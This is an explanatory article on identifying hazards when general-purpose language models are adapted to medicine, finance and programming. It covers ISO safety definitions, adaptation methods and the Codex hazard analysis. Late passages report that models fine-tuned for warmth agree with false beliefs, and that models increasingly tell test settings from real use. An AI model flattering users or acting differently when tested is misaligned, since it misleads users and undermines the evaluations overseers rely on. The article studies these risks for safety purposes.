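# Identifying hazards when general-purpose language models are adapted to medicine, finance, programming and other high-stakes work

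## Background: what a hazard is, and how one model comes to be used in many high-stakes fields

A general-purpose language model is a computer program that is trained on a very large and varied body of text and can do many tasks without being built for each one. Two well-known families are OpenAI's GPT models, which run the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Claude. Hospitals, banks and software firms now adapt such models to work in which a mistake can injure someone or cost them a great deal of money. Hazard identification means working out what could cause harm in such uses before it does. Engineers have long done this for machines and medical devices, whose makers normally know what the product is for. The maker of a general-purpose model knows much less about how it will be used, which causes most of the difficulty in identifying its hazards.

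### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety engineers use the words "harm", "hazard" and "risk" more strictly than people do in everyday speech. The usual definitions come from *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk-management standard numbered ISO 14971, has the same three definitions and covers software as well as hardware. ISO confirmed it as current in March 2025.

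That notion of harm was developed for physical products. In finance or public administration, a mistake may empty a pension account or put a false record in a court file without physically injuring anyone, so for language models harm has to include financial loss and damage to institutions.

A language model might leave a patient's penicillin allergy out of a discharge summary, the letter that tells the family doctor what happened in hospital. The omission is a hazard, even though it may never cause harm. If the letter reaches a doctor who relies on it and has no other record of the allergy, the patient is in what ISO and IEC call a hazardous situation, a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. If the patient develops a chest infection two weeks later and the doctor prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, the prescription is the hazardous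 event. The harm is the allergic reaction, which can be fatal. In a related guide for medical-device standards, ISO/IEC (2019) presents the same idea as a sequence of events that turns a hazard into a hazardous situation.

The example is realistic. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* covers software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. It lists missing critical information first among the clinical hazards, followed by incorrect information or context, and then delayed outputs.

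Guide 51 splits the probability of harm into three parts: how often people meet the hazard, how often the hazardous event then occurs, and how far anyone can still avoid or limit the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the tool drops the allergy from 1 in 500 summaries of allergic patients, a doctor who relies on such a summary prescribes the wrong drug 1 time in 50, and a pharmacist or the patient catches the mistake 9 times in 10. Then one patient is harmed for every 250,000 summaries. If neither could catch the mistake, the same model would lead to one harmed patient for every 25,000. So the risk depends heavily on where the tool is used. Nobody can estimate this risk until someone has identified the omission as a hazard.

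People who do this work disagree about which link in the chain to call the "hazard". The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device makers, gives the example of a patient harmed because a bug made software display the wrong medication. ISO defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, which fits the bug, the wrong display and the wrong medication. The institute recommends reserving the word for the last element before the hazardous situation, which makes the bug a root cause. By that rule, the hazard in the allergy case would be the amoxicillin. For language models, it is more useful to reserve the word for the faulty output or action, here the incomplete letter, because the people who build and test the system can look for it. When two teams compare lists, one may list something as a hazard that the other lists as a cause, so a gap between the lists can be hard to see.

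Under Guide 51, the analyst first identifies the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and anyone else the product affects. The analyst then identifies the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. Hazard identification comes next and covers every stage from installation to disposal. The analyst then estimates the risk and reduces it where it is too high. ISO 14971 has the same order.

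Intended use is therefore very important. In ISO 14971, its typical elements include the medical indication, patient population, kind of user, environment of use and operating principle. The maker of an infusion pump can specify each of these, but for a language model on its own, almost all of them would be "unknown" or "any". For products that come without such information, Guide 51 allows generally understood patterns of usage to be used instead, but this works only if those patterns have had time to form.

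Guide 51 also notes that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, whereas ISO and IEC take it to mean protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm. A product can be safe in the second sense and still contain a hazard that nobody has recognised.

### What makes a use high-stakes

A use is high-stakes when errors in it are severe, hard to reverse, or hard for the user to notice. The second and third conditions affect the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm, which is the last of Guide 51's three parts. Users can't correct an error they haven't noticed, and noticing it doesn't help much after a payment has gone out or a database has been erased.

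Language models' errors are especially hard to notice. A medical summary that leaves out an allergy reads as well as a complete one. Patients ask what a lab result means because they don't know, so they are poorly placed to judge the answer. A bank clerk who receives a tidy customer file can't tell from the file which document is missing.

The stakes depend on how a model is used, not on the model itself, and they can rise during a conversation without anyone saying so. A request for a recipe is usually harmless, but the wrong ingredient could seriously harm someone with a nut allergy. The risk also depends on the setting. ISO/IEC Guide 51 notes that employers can often control risks better than households can, through training, procedures and equipment. A hospital can require a second check on every drafted letter, while someone reading medical advice on a phone at home has only their own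 judgement.

### Four ways to adapt a general-purpose model

Adaptation is any process that fits a general-purpose model to a particular use. There are four main ways to do this, and most products combine several. The organisation that trains and releases the model is called the model developer, and an organisation that builds a product on it is called a downstream developer.

The cheapest way to adapt a model is to write instructions for it, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The developer adds a fixed text before whatever the user types, and the model computes its answer from both. The text may be one line about tone or a long procedure full of domain knowledge, and companies now package the long kind as "skills" or "templates". Anthropic introduced Claude for Healthcare with a sample skill for prior authorisation, the approval that a US health insurer gives before it will pay for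 certain treatments. Each organisation can rewrite the skill to match its own policies. OpenAI for Healthcare offers hospitals shared templates for discharge summaries and patient instructions (OpenAI, 2026). Patients can also add their own instructions, for instance to keep sensitive topics out of the answers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). Templates make the output more uniform, including its mistakes. If a hospital's discharge template has no line for allergies, letter after letter can omit them.

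Retrieved documents supply information that was missing from the model's training or has changed since. When a user asks a question, software searches a collection of documents and adds passages that look relevant to the model's input. Again, the model itself does not change. ChatGPT for Healthcare, the workspace OpenAI sells to hospitals, searches research papers, public health guidance and clinical guidelines, and can also search the hospital's own policies and care pathways. OpenAI builds the search, and the hospital chooses which of its own documents to include and keeps them current. Outdated or missing records then also become hazards. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) warns users of this problem, giving the example of a medication that stays on the record after the patient has stopped taking it.

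Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, by continuing its training on a smaller, usually specialised set of examples, such as clinical questions with good answers. Because the model uses the same weights for every task, improving it at one task can change its behaviour on others, and can weaken the safety behaviour that the model developer trained in earlier. Model developers do some of this specialised training themselves. OpenAI refers to "dedicated training" for the models behind health conversations, without specifying the method, and reports that feedback from more than 260 physicians on over 600,000 outputs informed its training. Downstream developers can also fine-tune a model, either through a service that the model developer offers or directly, if the weights are public.

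When a model is connected to tools, software interprets part of its output as commands and carries them out, for example to look up a record, fill in a spreadsheet, send a message or run a program. An agent is a system that works through a task in many such steps, choosing each one based on the last. Makers use the word "connector" rather loosely. A connector to PubMed, the database of biomedical literature, only reads, so it amounts to retrieval, while an email add-in that arranges meetings changes something outside the conversation. With read-only access, a wrong output is still text that a person may check, but with write access the error may already have taken effect by the time anyone looks.

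The financial products in Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* combine several ways of adapting a model. Each agent template includes instructions and domain knowledge, connectors to the data, and "subagents", which are further Claude models that the main agent calls on for narrower jobs such as checking a method. A firm can run the template beside an analyst, or let it run by itself on Anthropic's platform, either on a nightly schedule or throughout a deal that takes hours to close. For agents that run by themselves, Anthropic supplies separate permissions for each tool, a store for passwords and keys, and a log of every tool call. These controls are sensible, but someone still has to know which log entries would be a bad sign.

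The parties involved no longer divide neatly into model developers and downstream developers. OpenAI and Anthropic train models and also sell adapted products, so they are in effect downstream developers too. OpenAI names Abridge, Ambience and EliseAI among the companies that build healthcare tools on its programming interface. Consultancies adapt models for clients. A hospital that loads its own policies and edits a template has also built part of the system, though it might not call itself a developer.

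Each of them can see a different part of the allergy problem. The model developer may have measured how often its model drops details from long records. The company that sells the letter-writing tool knows what information its template calls for, and someone at the hospital knows that allergies are stored in a separate database that the tool isn't connected to. It's quite possible that no single person knows all three things.

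Under ISO 14971, anyone who modifies a medical device or changes its intended use, and offers it under their own name without acting for the original manufacturer, should count as the manufacturer of the modified device. Someone who only adapts the device for an individual patient, following the instructions and without changing its intended use, does not. The rule depends on having an original intended use to compare against. A general-purpose model usually has no intended medical use, so the first party to declare one takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities, including finding hazards in a component that someone else trained.

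### The range of uses in 2026

Makers' product pages are good evidence of what is on sale and its declared purpose, but because they are sales material, they are poor evidence of how well a product works or what customers do with it.

In medicine, OpenAI and Anthropic sell to patients, clinicians and insurers. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health to a small group of users in January 2026 and opened a revised version to users across the United States in July. People can connect medical records and fitness data, then ask what a test result means or how to prepare for an appointment. Anthropic lets paying US subscribers connect lab results and health records to Claude, which it designed to add disclaimers and refer people to professionals. Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026) described that release as aimed at consumers, hospitals, insurers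 and drug companies.

Ambient scribes are software that listens to clinicians at work and drafts clinical notes. Companies such as Abridge and Ambience sell clinical documentation tools built on OpenAI's models, and Anthropic invites start-ups to build scribes on its own platform. The clinician is supposed to read the draft before it enters the record. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* states that staff remain professionally responsible for the information a scribe collects on their behalf, but this responsibility doesn't make omissions easier to spot.

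OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Healthcare, which offers decision support, one day after ChatGPT Health. The announcement shows a screen with a table of possible diagnoses, their likelihoods and the cited sources. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports on another version for literature reviews, referral letters and reasoning through cases, which is free to verified physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the US.

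OpenAI says the consumer product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but it promotes the hospital product partly as a way to get patients to the right diagnosis and treatment sooner. The same answer about chest pain would therefore fall within the intended use of the hospital product but outside that of the consumer product. In Britain, intended use has legal effect. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* explains that scribing products count as medical devices if they are intended to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions. A software update that adds suggested diagnoses could plausibly move a plain note-taker into that category.

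Some healthcare uses that look administrative have clinical consequences. Claude can compare a request for prior authorisation with the insurer's rules and the patient's record and propose a decision. It can also sort patients' messages to a clinic to identify those that need immediate attention. An error in the first task may delay a treatment, and an error in the second may delay the response to an urgent message. Such tools are also being connected to more healthcare software. OpenAI's *ChatGPT connects health records and healthcare sources* describes a link to electronic health records that a hospital's administrator switches on, and OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* introduces agents that work across healthcare software.

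Similarly, Anthropic released ten agent templates for financial firms in May 2026. According to Quartz (2026), their tasks include pitchbooks (the presentations that bankers take to prospective clients), credit memos, customer checks and audits of financial statements. For research, one agent reads company filings and earnings-call transcripts, updates the analyst's financial model and flags changes relevant to the investment case. Another follows news and broker reports on a sector. For client communication, agents draft pitchbooks and assemble briefings before meetings.

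The ten supply figures and flagged items on which a fund manager may buy or sell, but none of them places trades. As with the missing allergy, a report that misses an item still looks finished.

Other financial uses affect people who never chose to deal with a language model. One template gathers documents for "know your customer" checks, in which a bank verifies who its clients are. FIS, a company whose software serves thousands of financial institutions, is building an agent with Anthropic that it expects to cut money-laundering investigations from days to minutes, with credit decisions and fraud prevention to follow. Such an agent may let criminal money through by wrongly clearing a case, or cause an honest customer to lose access to an account by wrongly escalating one. Anthropic says users review and approve the work before it goes to a client or takes effect, but it is unclear how closely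 anyone can review the work of an agent that has gone through a whole book of deals overnight. Anthropic's guide to agents in finance cites a 2026 survey by the chip maker NVIDIA in which 42% of firms were using or assessing agents, a figure that does not separate firms that rely on agents from those still trying them out.

In programming, the older product is code completion, which suggests the next lines as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects them. GitHub Copilot, introduced in 2021, made it familiar. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do longer stretches of work. Given a goal, an agent edits files, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. If it also has the credentials for a company's servers, it can change systems that customers are using.

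Coding agents have spread well beyond software companies. Anthropic's finance page quotes Walleye Capital, a hedge fund of 400 people, as saying that all its employees use Claude Code, including those in roles that aren't traditionally technical. Anthropic also lists modernising old code among the back-office jobs that financial firms give Claude. Its healthcare release includes a skill for developers who work with FHIR, the standard format for exchanging data between healthcare systems. Suppose an agent writes the link between two hospital systems and the allergy field is lost in the conversion. Every letter drafted from the converted data would then lack allergy information, however good the drafting model, and the people testing the letter-writing tool might never check the link.

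Law and public services use models for similar work, reading long documents and drafting new ones. The start-up Harvey sells law firms a research and drafting assistant built on general-purpose models. Anthropic offers drug companies help finding gaps in their regulatory submissions and drafting replies to regulators' questions. Its model Claude can also consult the coverage rules of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. The AI scribes that NHS England writes about are also used within a public service.

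### An unforeseen field and an unforeseen hazard

A model developer can miss a hazard for two reasons that are easily confused. The developer may never have considered that anyone would use the model in that field. For example, nobody tested it on drug doses because nobody expected a clinic to ask about them. Or the developer may know the field well, and may even have built a product for it, but not have foreseen the particular task, group of users or way of working that creates the hazard.

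By 2026, the second case is the common one in medicine, finance and programming. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell healthcare products and coding agents, and Anthropic also sells finance products, so their staff should expect doctors and bankers to use the models. The first case remains possible in smaller trades for which no one has made a product.

OpenAI's consumer health product is an unusually well-documented case of people using a model in a way its developer did not foresee. The January 2026 version had a separate space for health, which kept health records and memories out of ordinary chats. ChatGPT would suggest moving there when a health question came up elsewhere. OpenAI had foreseen the field, worked with hundreds of physicians and built dedicated protections. But by July it had found that, among people with access, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside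 the separate space and its protections. Health came up during other tasks, such as when someone with a food allergy searched for recipes.

The figure is OpenAI's own, from early users, and the announcement does not define a health-related conversation. It is evidence of a wrong guess about users' behaviour, not of any injury. But the fix changed the hazards. Under the first design, someone who asked for recipes in an ordinary chat got an answer that did not take into account the allergy in their health record. The July version can use connected health information in any conversation, with the user's permission. This reduces that problem but creates another, because health details may now be shared through other connected tools. OpenAI added checks for this and gives the example of sending a running partner a training plan based on one's health data. A list of hazards made in January would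 have been out of date by July, even though the product's maker and general purpose had not changed.

There is less evidence on unforeseen tasks. In a testimonial on Anthropic's finance page, a customer discussing preparation for client meetings mentions "new use cases we didn't anticipate". The customer does not specify those uses, and the remark is more about what the customer expected than what Anthropic expected. It appears on the page as praise, since buyers of a general-purpose tool want to find new uses for it, but an existing list of hazards may not cover those uses.

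Unforeseen users can cause just as much trouble. A programmer can in principle read the code an agent writes, but some of Walleye's non-technical staff presumably can't, or not well. An assumption that the user will catch mistakes therefore fails for them, even though the tool and the task are the same. Similarly, individual clinicians can sign up for ChatGPT for Clinicians when their hospital already runs ChatGPT for Healthcare. A hospital that studied the hazards of its own workspace, with its policy documents loaded, may therefore have some staff working in a different one.

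A hazard can also escape notice when the field, the task and the user are all as expected. OpenAI lists drafting discharge summaries as a use, and NHS England lists missing information as a hazard. Someone who had read both lists still wouldn't know that a particular hospital keeps allergies in a database that the tool doesn't search.

How much of this a developer should have foreseen depends partly on how "foreseeable" is defined. Under Guide 51, developers should consider uses that are readily predictable from the collective experience of the product's users. People have used ladders and kettles for generations, but nobody had yet used OpenAI's separate space for health when the company designed it, so there was no such experience to draw on.

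## The theoretical case that a general-purpose model's hazards cannot all be listed in advance

Some researchers argue that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all of the model's hazards before release, however hard it looks. The argument has three premises:

1. Whether an output is hazardous depends on who acts on it and where.
2. Other people choose those settings after release.
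3. Tests in some settings do not reveal how the model will behave in others.

If all of this is true, some settings are still unknown and untested at release, so the developer's list will omit any hazards specific to them.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic set out much of this reasoning in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They also explain why companies release such models anyway. A developer can predict fairly well that a larger model will be better on average, which makes the investment attractive, but can't predict in detail what the model will do or what people will ask of it.

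The conclusion applies only to a complete list made in advance by the company that trained the model. That company might still list the most common or the worst hazards, and a hospital that has already decided how it will use the model is in a better position to list its own.

### One missing line in three settings

Suppose a model summarises long documents well but occasionally omits a line. A hospital, a wealth manager and a software firm all use it, and each gets a summary that is missing one important line.

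| Use | The missing line | What someone does next | What could still catch the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital discharge letter | The patient is allergic to penicillin | A family doctor prescribes amoxicillin | The pharmacist or the patient |
| Summary of a client's portfolio | The client has pledged the bonds as security for a loan | An adviser sells the bonds | The bank that holds them, if it has a record of the pledge |
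| Summary of changes for a code review | One change removes the check that a user has logged in | A senior programmer approves the changes | An automated test, if someone wrote one for that check |

The model makes the same mistake each time, and a general test for omissions would score all three summaries alike, but the consequences have little in common. The patient may have a fatal reaction, and the client may have to repay the loan at once. The software firm can restore the login check in minutes, but it can't recover the customer records that strangers copied in the meantime.

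Whether a letter is dangerous can depend on who uses it and for what. A discharge letter that omits the patient's allergy endangers the patient if it goes to the family doctor, but does no harm if a clerk uses it only to count free beds.

One could object that this confuses hazard with risk. Perhaps the missing line is a hazard everywhere, and the setting changes only how likely and severe the harm is. The developer could then cover all three cases by listing "leaves out important information" once.

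The objection is a good one because the argument depends heavily on how detailed the entries are. Anyone can complete a list of hazards if its entries are broad enough. "The output may be wrong, or someone may misuse it" covers nearly everything, but a tester couldn't use it to decide what to look for, and an engineer couldn't use it to decide what to block. An entry that would help the hospital has to mention allergies, and probably also where the hospital records them.

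Hazards can usefully be listed at a level between these extremes. Omission and fabrication (output with no basis in fact, often called hallucination) occur in medicine, finance, law and programming alike. A model developer can list both, measure how often they occur in long documents and publish the rates without knowing who its customers will be. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), produced by a large international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, developers had not always managed to prevent even well-known harmful behaviours, such as hallucination, in foreseeable circumstances. Developers already know about hazards of this kind, so their problem is preventing them.

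Roel Dobbe, an AI safety researcher at Delft University of Technology, argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) that once people know a kind of malfunction occurs in use, it is foreseeable for developers, even if an ordinary user has no chance of spotting it. So a developer that knows its model drops lines can't excuse an allergy missing from its output by saying that nobody can foresee everything.

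A list of failure types covers only cases in which the model gets something wrong. Dobbe gives the example of facial recognition, which can work perfectly and still help someone with bad intentions single out a group of people. Similarly, a language model can write a complete and accurate discharge letter that reveals the patient's illness if it reaches their employer, and no test of accuracy would flag that disclosure.

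Experiments can help determine how far a general list of hazards applies to a specialised field. One study, for example, tested general safety filters on financial hazards.

### How quickly a detailed list grows

A made-up count gives an idea of the size of a detailed list. Suppose a developer considers 10 types of failure, 50 tasks, 8 kinds of user and 5 positions in a workflow, such as a first draft, a second opinion or the final check before something takes effect. The number of combinations is

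10 × 50 × 8 × 5 = 20,000.

A ninth kind of user adds 2,500. If the developer distinguishes four levels of access to tools, from none to full control of an account, the original 20,000 becomes 80,000.

These numbers alone don't make the job impossible, because large companies do take on slow, expensive projects. If one analyst can screen 20 combinations a day, ten analysts could screen 20,000 in 100 working days, and they could dismiss most of them quickly. Screening 80,000 would take them 400 working days, by which time the developer would probably have released another model.

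The harder part is listing what goes into these combinations. A developer can learn about types of failure by studying its model, but the tasks, users and workflow positions come from customers, many of whom haven't thought of them yet. A team could work through all 20,000 combinations and still miss a task that wasn't among the original fifty.

### Who chooses the setting

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines an "open-ended domain" as an environment with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use a system. Users can type anything into a language model, so developers cannot test every input. People speak thousands of languages, for example, and a model may behave differently in each.

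A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described how a small number of models had come to underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. This makes it difficult for developers and regulators to know all the applications that depend on a given model, and a fault in that model can affect all of them at once.

One remedy is to restrict how the model is used. A developer can publish rules on acceptable use and keep the model on its own servers so it can cut off customers who break the rules. A downstream developer can go further and build a product for a single purpose.

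Ganguli and colleagues describe a case in which building for a single purpose did not confine a model to that purpose. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text-based fantasy game, had fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to play along with the player's story. With the right inputs, players could get it to discuss any subject, so the game in effect gave them access to the whole of GPT-3. Its makers had declared a narrow intended use, but players could still enter any text and the model could still respond to it.

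AI Dungeon is one early case and doesn't prove that restrictions always fail. A hospital, for example, could remove the text box, so that the software sends the model only fixed fields from the patient's record and accepts only a letter in return. This would rule out many settings. But the hospital or its supplier has to do this, because the model developer would lose most of its market if it sold the model only in that form.

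Developers can also observe how people use their models. OpenAI learned this way that most health conversations were taking place outside the space it had built for them. In the essay *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is far easier to find malicious use afterwards, from an account's many queries, than to build safety into the model itself.

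Developers can observe how a model is used only after release, so observation can correct their list of hazards but cannot complete it in advance. Observation is also incomplete. The developer's logs may contain a discharge letter but not the prescription that a family doctor wrote because of it. If the developer publishes the model's weights, other people can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot observe its use. Bengio and colleagues note that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace.

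### What tests in one setting reveal about another

Large language models are predictable in one respect. During training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its average error at this task is called the "loss". As developers increase the model's size, the amount of data and the computing power together, the loss falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. Ganguli and colleagues show that the curve holds over several orders of magnitude.

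But a smooth average can hide sudden changes in performance on particular tasks. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the conditions on a given day. Their clearest example is three-digit addition by versions of GPT-3. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (another name for weights) got under 1% of the sums right. A model with 13 billion got 8% right, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Someone who had tested only the small models would have concluded that these systems can't add three-digit numbers.

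Part of this jump may come from the scoring. If a model gets each of three digits right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*³. As *p* rises from 0.20 to 0.43 and then to 0.93, the score rises from under 1% to 8% and then to 80%. A fairly steady improvement in accuracy on single digits can therefore appear as a jump in the score, and a researcher who had measured that accuracy might have predicted the jump. That weakens the case for unpredictability, though the researcher would still have had to think of testing addition.

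To show how a harmful ability might go unnoticed, Ganguli and colleagues chose the task of predicting whether a criminal defendant would reoffend, for which nobody was likely to use a language model. They believe that language models should not be used for this. Their data covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had used the same data to examine COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and had found its scores inaccurate and racially biased.

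The researchers gave each model a short description of a defendant, including age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years. In one version, the description also included race. Before each question, the model received 50 examples with the correct answers, less than 1% of the data. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No".

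They measured accuracy and false positives, meaning people who the system predicted would reoffend but who didn't. The last column of the table shows the false positive rate for Black defendants divided by the rate for white defendants, so 1 means equal rates.

| System | Accuracy | Ratio of false positive rates, Black to white |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with 52 billion parameters, race not mentioned | 63% | 1.5 |
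| The same model, race mentioned | 63% | 2.21 |
| COMPAS | 66% | 1.92 |

So a model that nobody had built for the purpose came within three percentage points of a specialised tool, and when the description mentioned race, its errors were more unequal than those of COMPAS. Its false positive rates were nevertheless lower for both groups, at 30% for Black and 12.6% for white defendants, against 45% and 24% for COMPAS. (The model's two rates give a ratio of about 2.4 instead of 2.21, a discrepancy too small to change the comparison with COMPAS.)

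Ganguli and colleagues note that no system can satisfy all of the many measures of fairness at once. On another measure, the ratio of accuracy for Black and white defendants, they found no clear trend as models grew. They also caution that datasets like this one contain errors and measurement biases, so the results don't show what would happen in a real court, and that it is hard to make precise comparisons with a proprietary tool. The figures date from 2022 and don't carry over to the much stronger models of 2026.

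The experiment is good evidence that a model can have a harmful ability that nobody designed and nobody notices until someone tries the right input. It is weaker evidence that nobody could have foreseen the hazard, since Ganguli and colleagues thought of this task because people had been arguing about COMPAS for years. Developers can also list hazards they haven't observed by reasoning about what people might do with a model, as OpenAI's staff did in their hazard analysis of Codex, a model that writes code. So even if tests in one setting reveal little about another, a developer's list will be incomplete only if the developer also fails to think of some hazard through imagination or experience.

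Bengio and colleagues describe a more recent study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or agreeing with false beliefs, yet their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. This is troubling because a company might make a model's tone friendlier without repeating its safety tests. However, the researchers found the errors by testing for them, so the study shows only that the usual tests missed them.

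In another cited study, models with strong benchmark results gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. The number of interactions alone doesn't establish how often this happened.

Hazards are harder to list in advance when the model is only one part of a product. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that benchmarks may leave out the tools, users and permissions that determine what a system does outside the test. Similarly, a safeguard may have passed every test, none of which included the permissions that a customer later grants.

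The best answer to this problem is to sample outputs from real settings instead of relying on general benchmarks. If a tester checks *n* randomly chosen outputs and finds no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Suppose a hospital draws 1,500 allergic patients at random from its own records, and the tool mentions the allergy in every summary. The hospital can then be fairly confident that the tool omits the allergy from fewer than 1 in 500 such summaries.

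That knowledge is useful, and no general benchmark could have supplied it. But it covers only one kind of failure, in patients like those in the sample, and it stops being valid if the hospital changes its records or the developer updates the model. The next hospital has to start again. Before release, the developer usually has no such population to sample from, because the model has no users yet. It can borrow records from a few partners and hope that later customers resemble them. A newer problem, reported by Bengio and colleagues, is that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so even a well-chosen sample may give misleading results if something about it reveals that the model is being tested.

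### Can a general-purpose model be safe at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that, with a few exceptions, safety is not a property of a model, and that one has to specify a context before asking whether something is safe. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm lies in the page behind the link, which the model never receives, so a developer could not prevent a model from writing phishing emails without preventing it from writing emails at all.

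The phishing example is persuasive, but most hazards in medicine, finance and programming are of a different kind. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and think their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents. They leave aside overreliance on flawed models for medical or legal advice, and accept that studying the models makes sense there. Omitting a patient's allergy is much closer to overreliance than to phishing.

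Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or its use, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help. This seems right for the omitted line. If the developer trains the model to omit fewer lines, the hospital, the wealth manager and the software firm all benefit, and none of them could have done it as cheaply. But only the wealth manager can make its software check for pledged bonds before a sale.

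Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He was responding to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which he thought paid too much attention to technical fixes. His argument draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in whole systems, including the people and procedures in them. System safety holds that calling software safe is meaningless until someone specifies where it will operate.

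Dobbe also argues that while the strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can attempt, nothing physical stops a programmer from adding functions until nobody understands what the software should or shouldn't do. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, called this the "curse of flexibility", and Dobbe regards generative AI as its extreme case. For many safety-critical settings, he recommends simpler tools that engineers can analyse.

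The point about context applies to every component, so it proves less than the word "oxymoron" implies. The control software of an infusion pump, for example, isn't safe in isolation either. Dobbe's case against general-purpose models in particular therefore rests on their complexity, and on this he is more cautious than his slogan implies. He answers the question of whether such systems are fundamentally unsafe with "In some ways, yes".

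He also gives the best reply to his own argument. Weather forecasts in aviation are often wrong, but flying remains safe because crews receive updated measurements and train for sudden changes. A system can tolerate an unreliable component if its designers limit the effects of that component's errors. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* discusses a related approach, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. A hospital could write one for the model's use in discharge letters, even though nobody could write one covering every use of the model.

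The report also acknowledges that a safety case may omit important threats, so the problem of an incomplete list remains on a smaller scale. The hospital could set its software to hold back every letter until the allergy field contains an entry from the allergy database. This check would work whether the model dropped the line or never received it, and even with a simpler tool, but someone would have to tell the software's designers that the database exists.

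## Hazard analyses carried out before release

Engineers in fields such as aviation have long analysed designs for hazards before anyone uses the product, and several groups have now tried these methods on language models. The hazards they find depend a good deal on whether they start from what the model can do, the steps of a job, the losses they want to prevent, or a ready-made list of hazards.

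### OpenAI's analysis of Codex

The original Codex, which predates OpenAI's coding agent of the same name, was a GPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code from GitHub. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, describe how OpenAI analysed the model's hazards. They tested its abilities first, and admit that this order may seem odd. A conventional risk assessment relies on analysts who already know what the system can do and how it fails, as an engineer assessing a pump knows its maximum pressure, but nobody had comparable knowledge of Codex.

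The tests showed that Codex had narrow abilities. It could keep track of two or three related variables in a program but struggled with four or more. It could follow a short instruction, such as never dividing by zero, but failed at concurrency, where several processes run at once and share data. It did best on problems that fit into one function or module, and a single word in the request often determined whether the code was correct. An expert had to interpret and classify the outputs, so these findings are informed judgements more than measurements.

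The team then listed where hazards could come from. There were six sources:

- applications, such as health or safety-critical systems
- alignment, meaning how far the model's behaviour matches what the user intended
- the design of the surrounding product
- law and regulation
- defence and security
- economic and environmental effects

Each hazard received a severity rating from 1 (most severe) to 4. Category 1, "catastrophic", includes death and permanent total disability. Category 2, "critical", includes permanent partial disability and "consequential error" that affects many people. Category 3, "major", covers injury or consequential error affecting a few people, and category 4, "minor", covers errors and injuries without long-term harm. A consequential error is a misjudgement by a person or institution, caused by the model's output, that makes someone's life worse. Including such errors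 matters for medicine and finance, where the model does not physically act on anyone.

Each hazard also received a letter for its probability, from A (frequent) through B (probable), C (occasional) and D (remote) to E (improbable). The number and letter together form the hazard risk index, which determines what the company should do:

| Severity | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
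| 2 Critical | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 3 Major | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review |
| 4 Minor | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

"Unacceptable" means the company must stop and fix the problem at once, and "undesirable" means senior management must decide whether to accept the risk. Analysts would normally calculate such an index from data, but there was too little data on Codex, so the team estimated the letters from the results of the ability tests.

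One of the hazards in the published sample is that Codex completes buggy code with more buggy code. A programmer asks it to improve a program that contains a subtle mistake, the model adds more buggy code, and the finished product exposes its users' private data. The team rated this hazard 2B, which is unacceptable. They proposed running automatic checks on the code, training the model not to make malicious suggestions, and documenting its limitations. With these controls, the rating fell to 2C.

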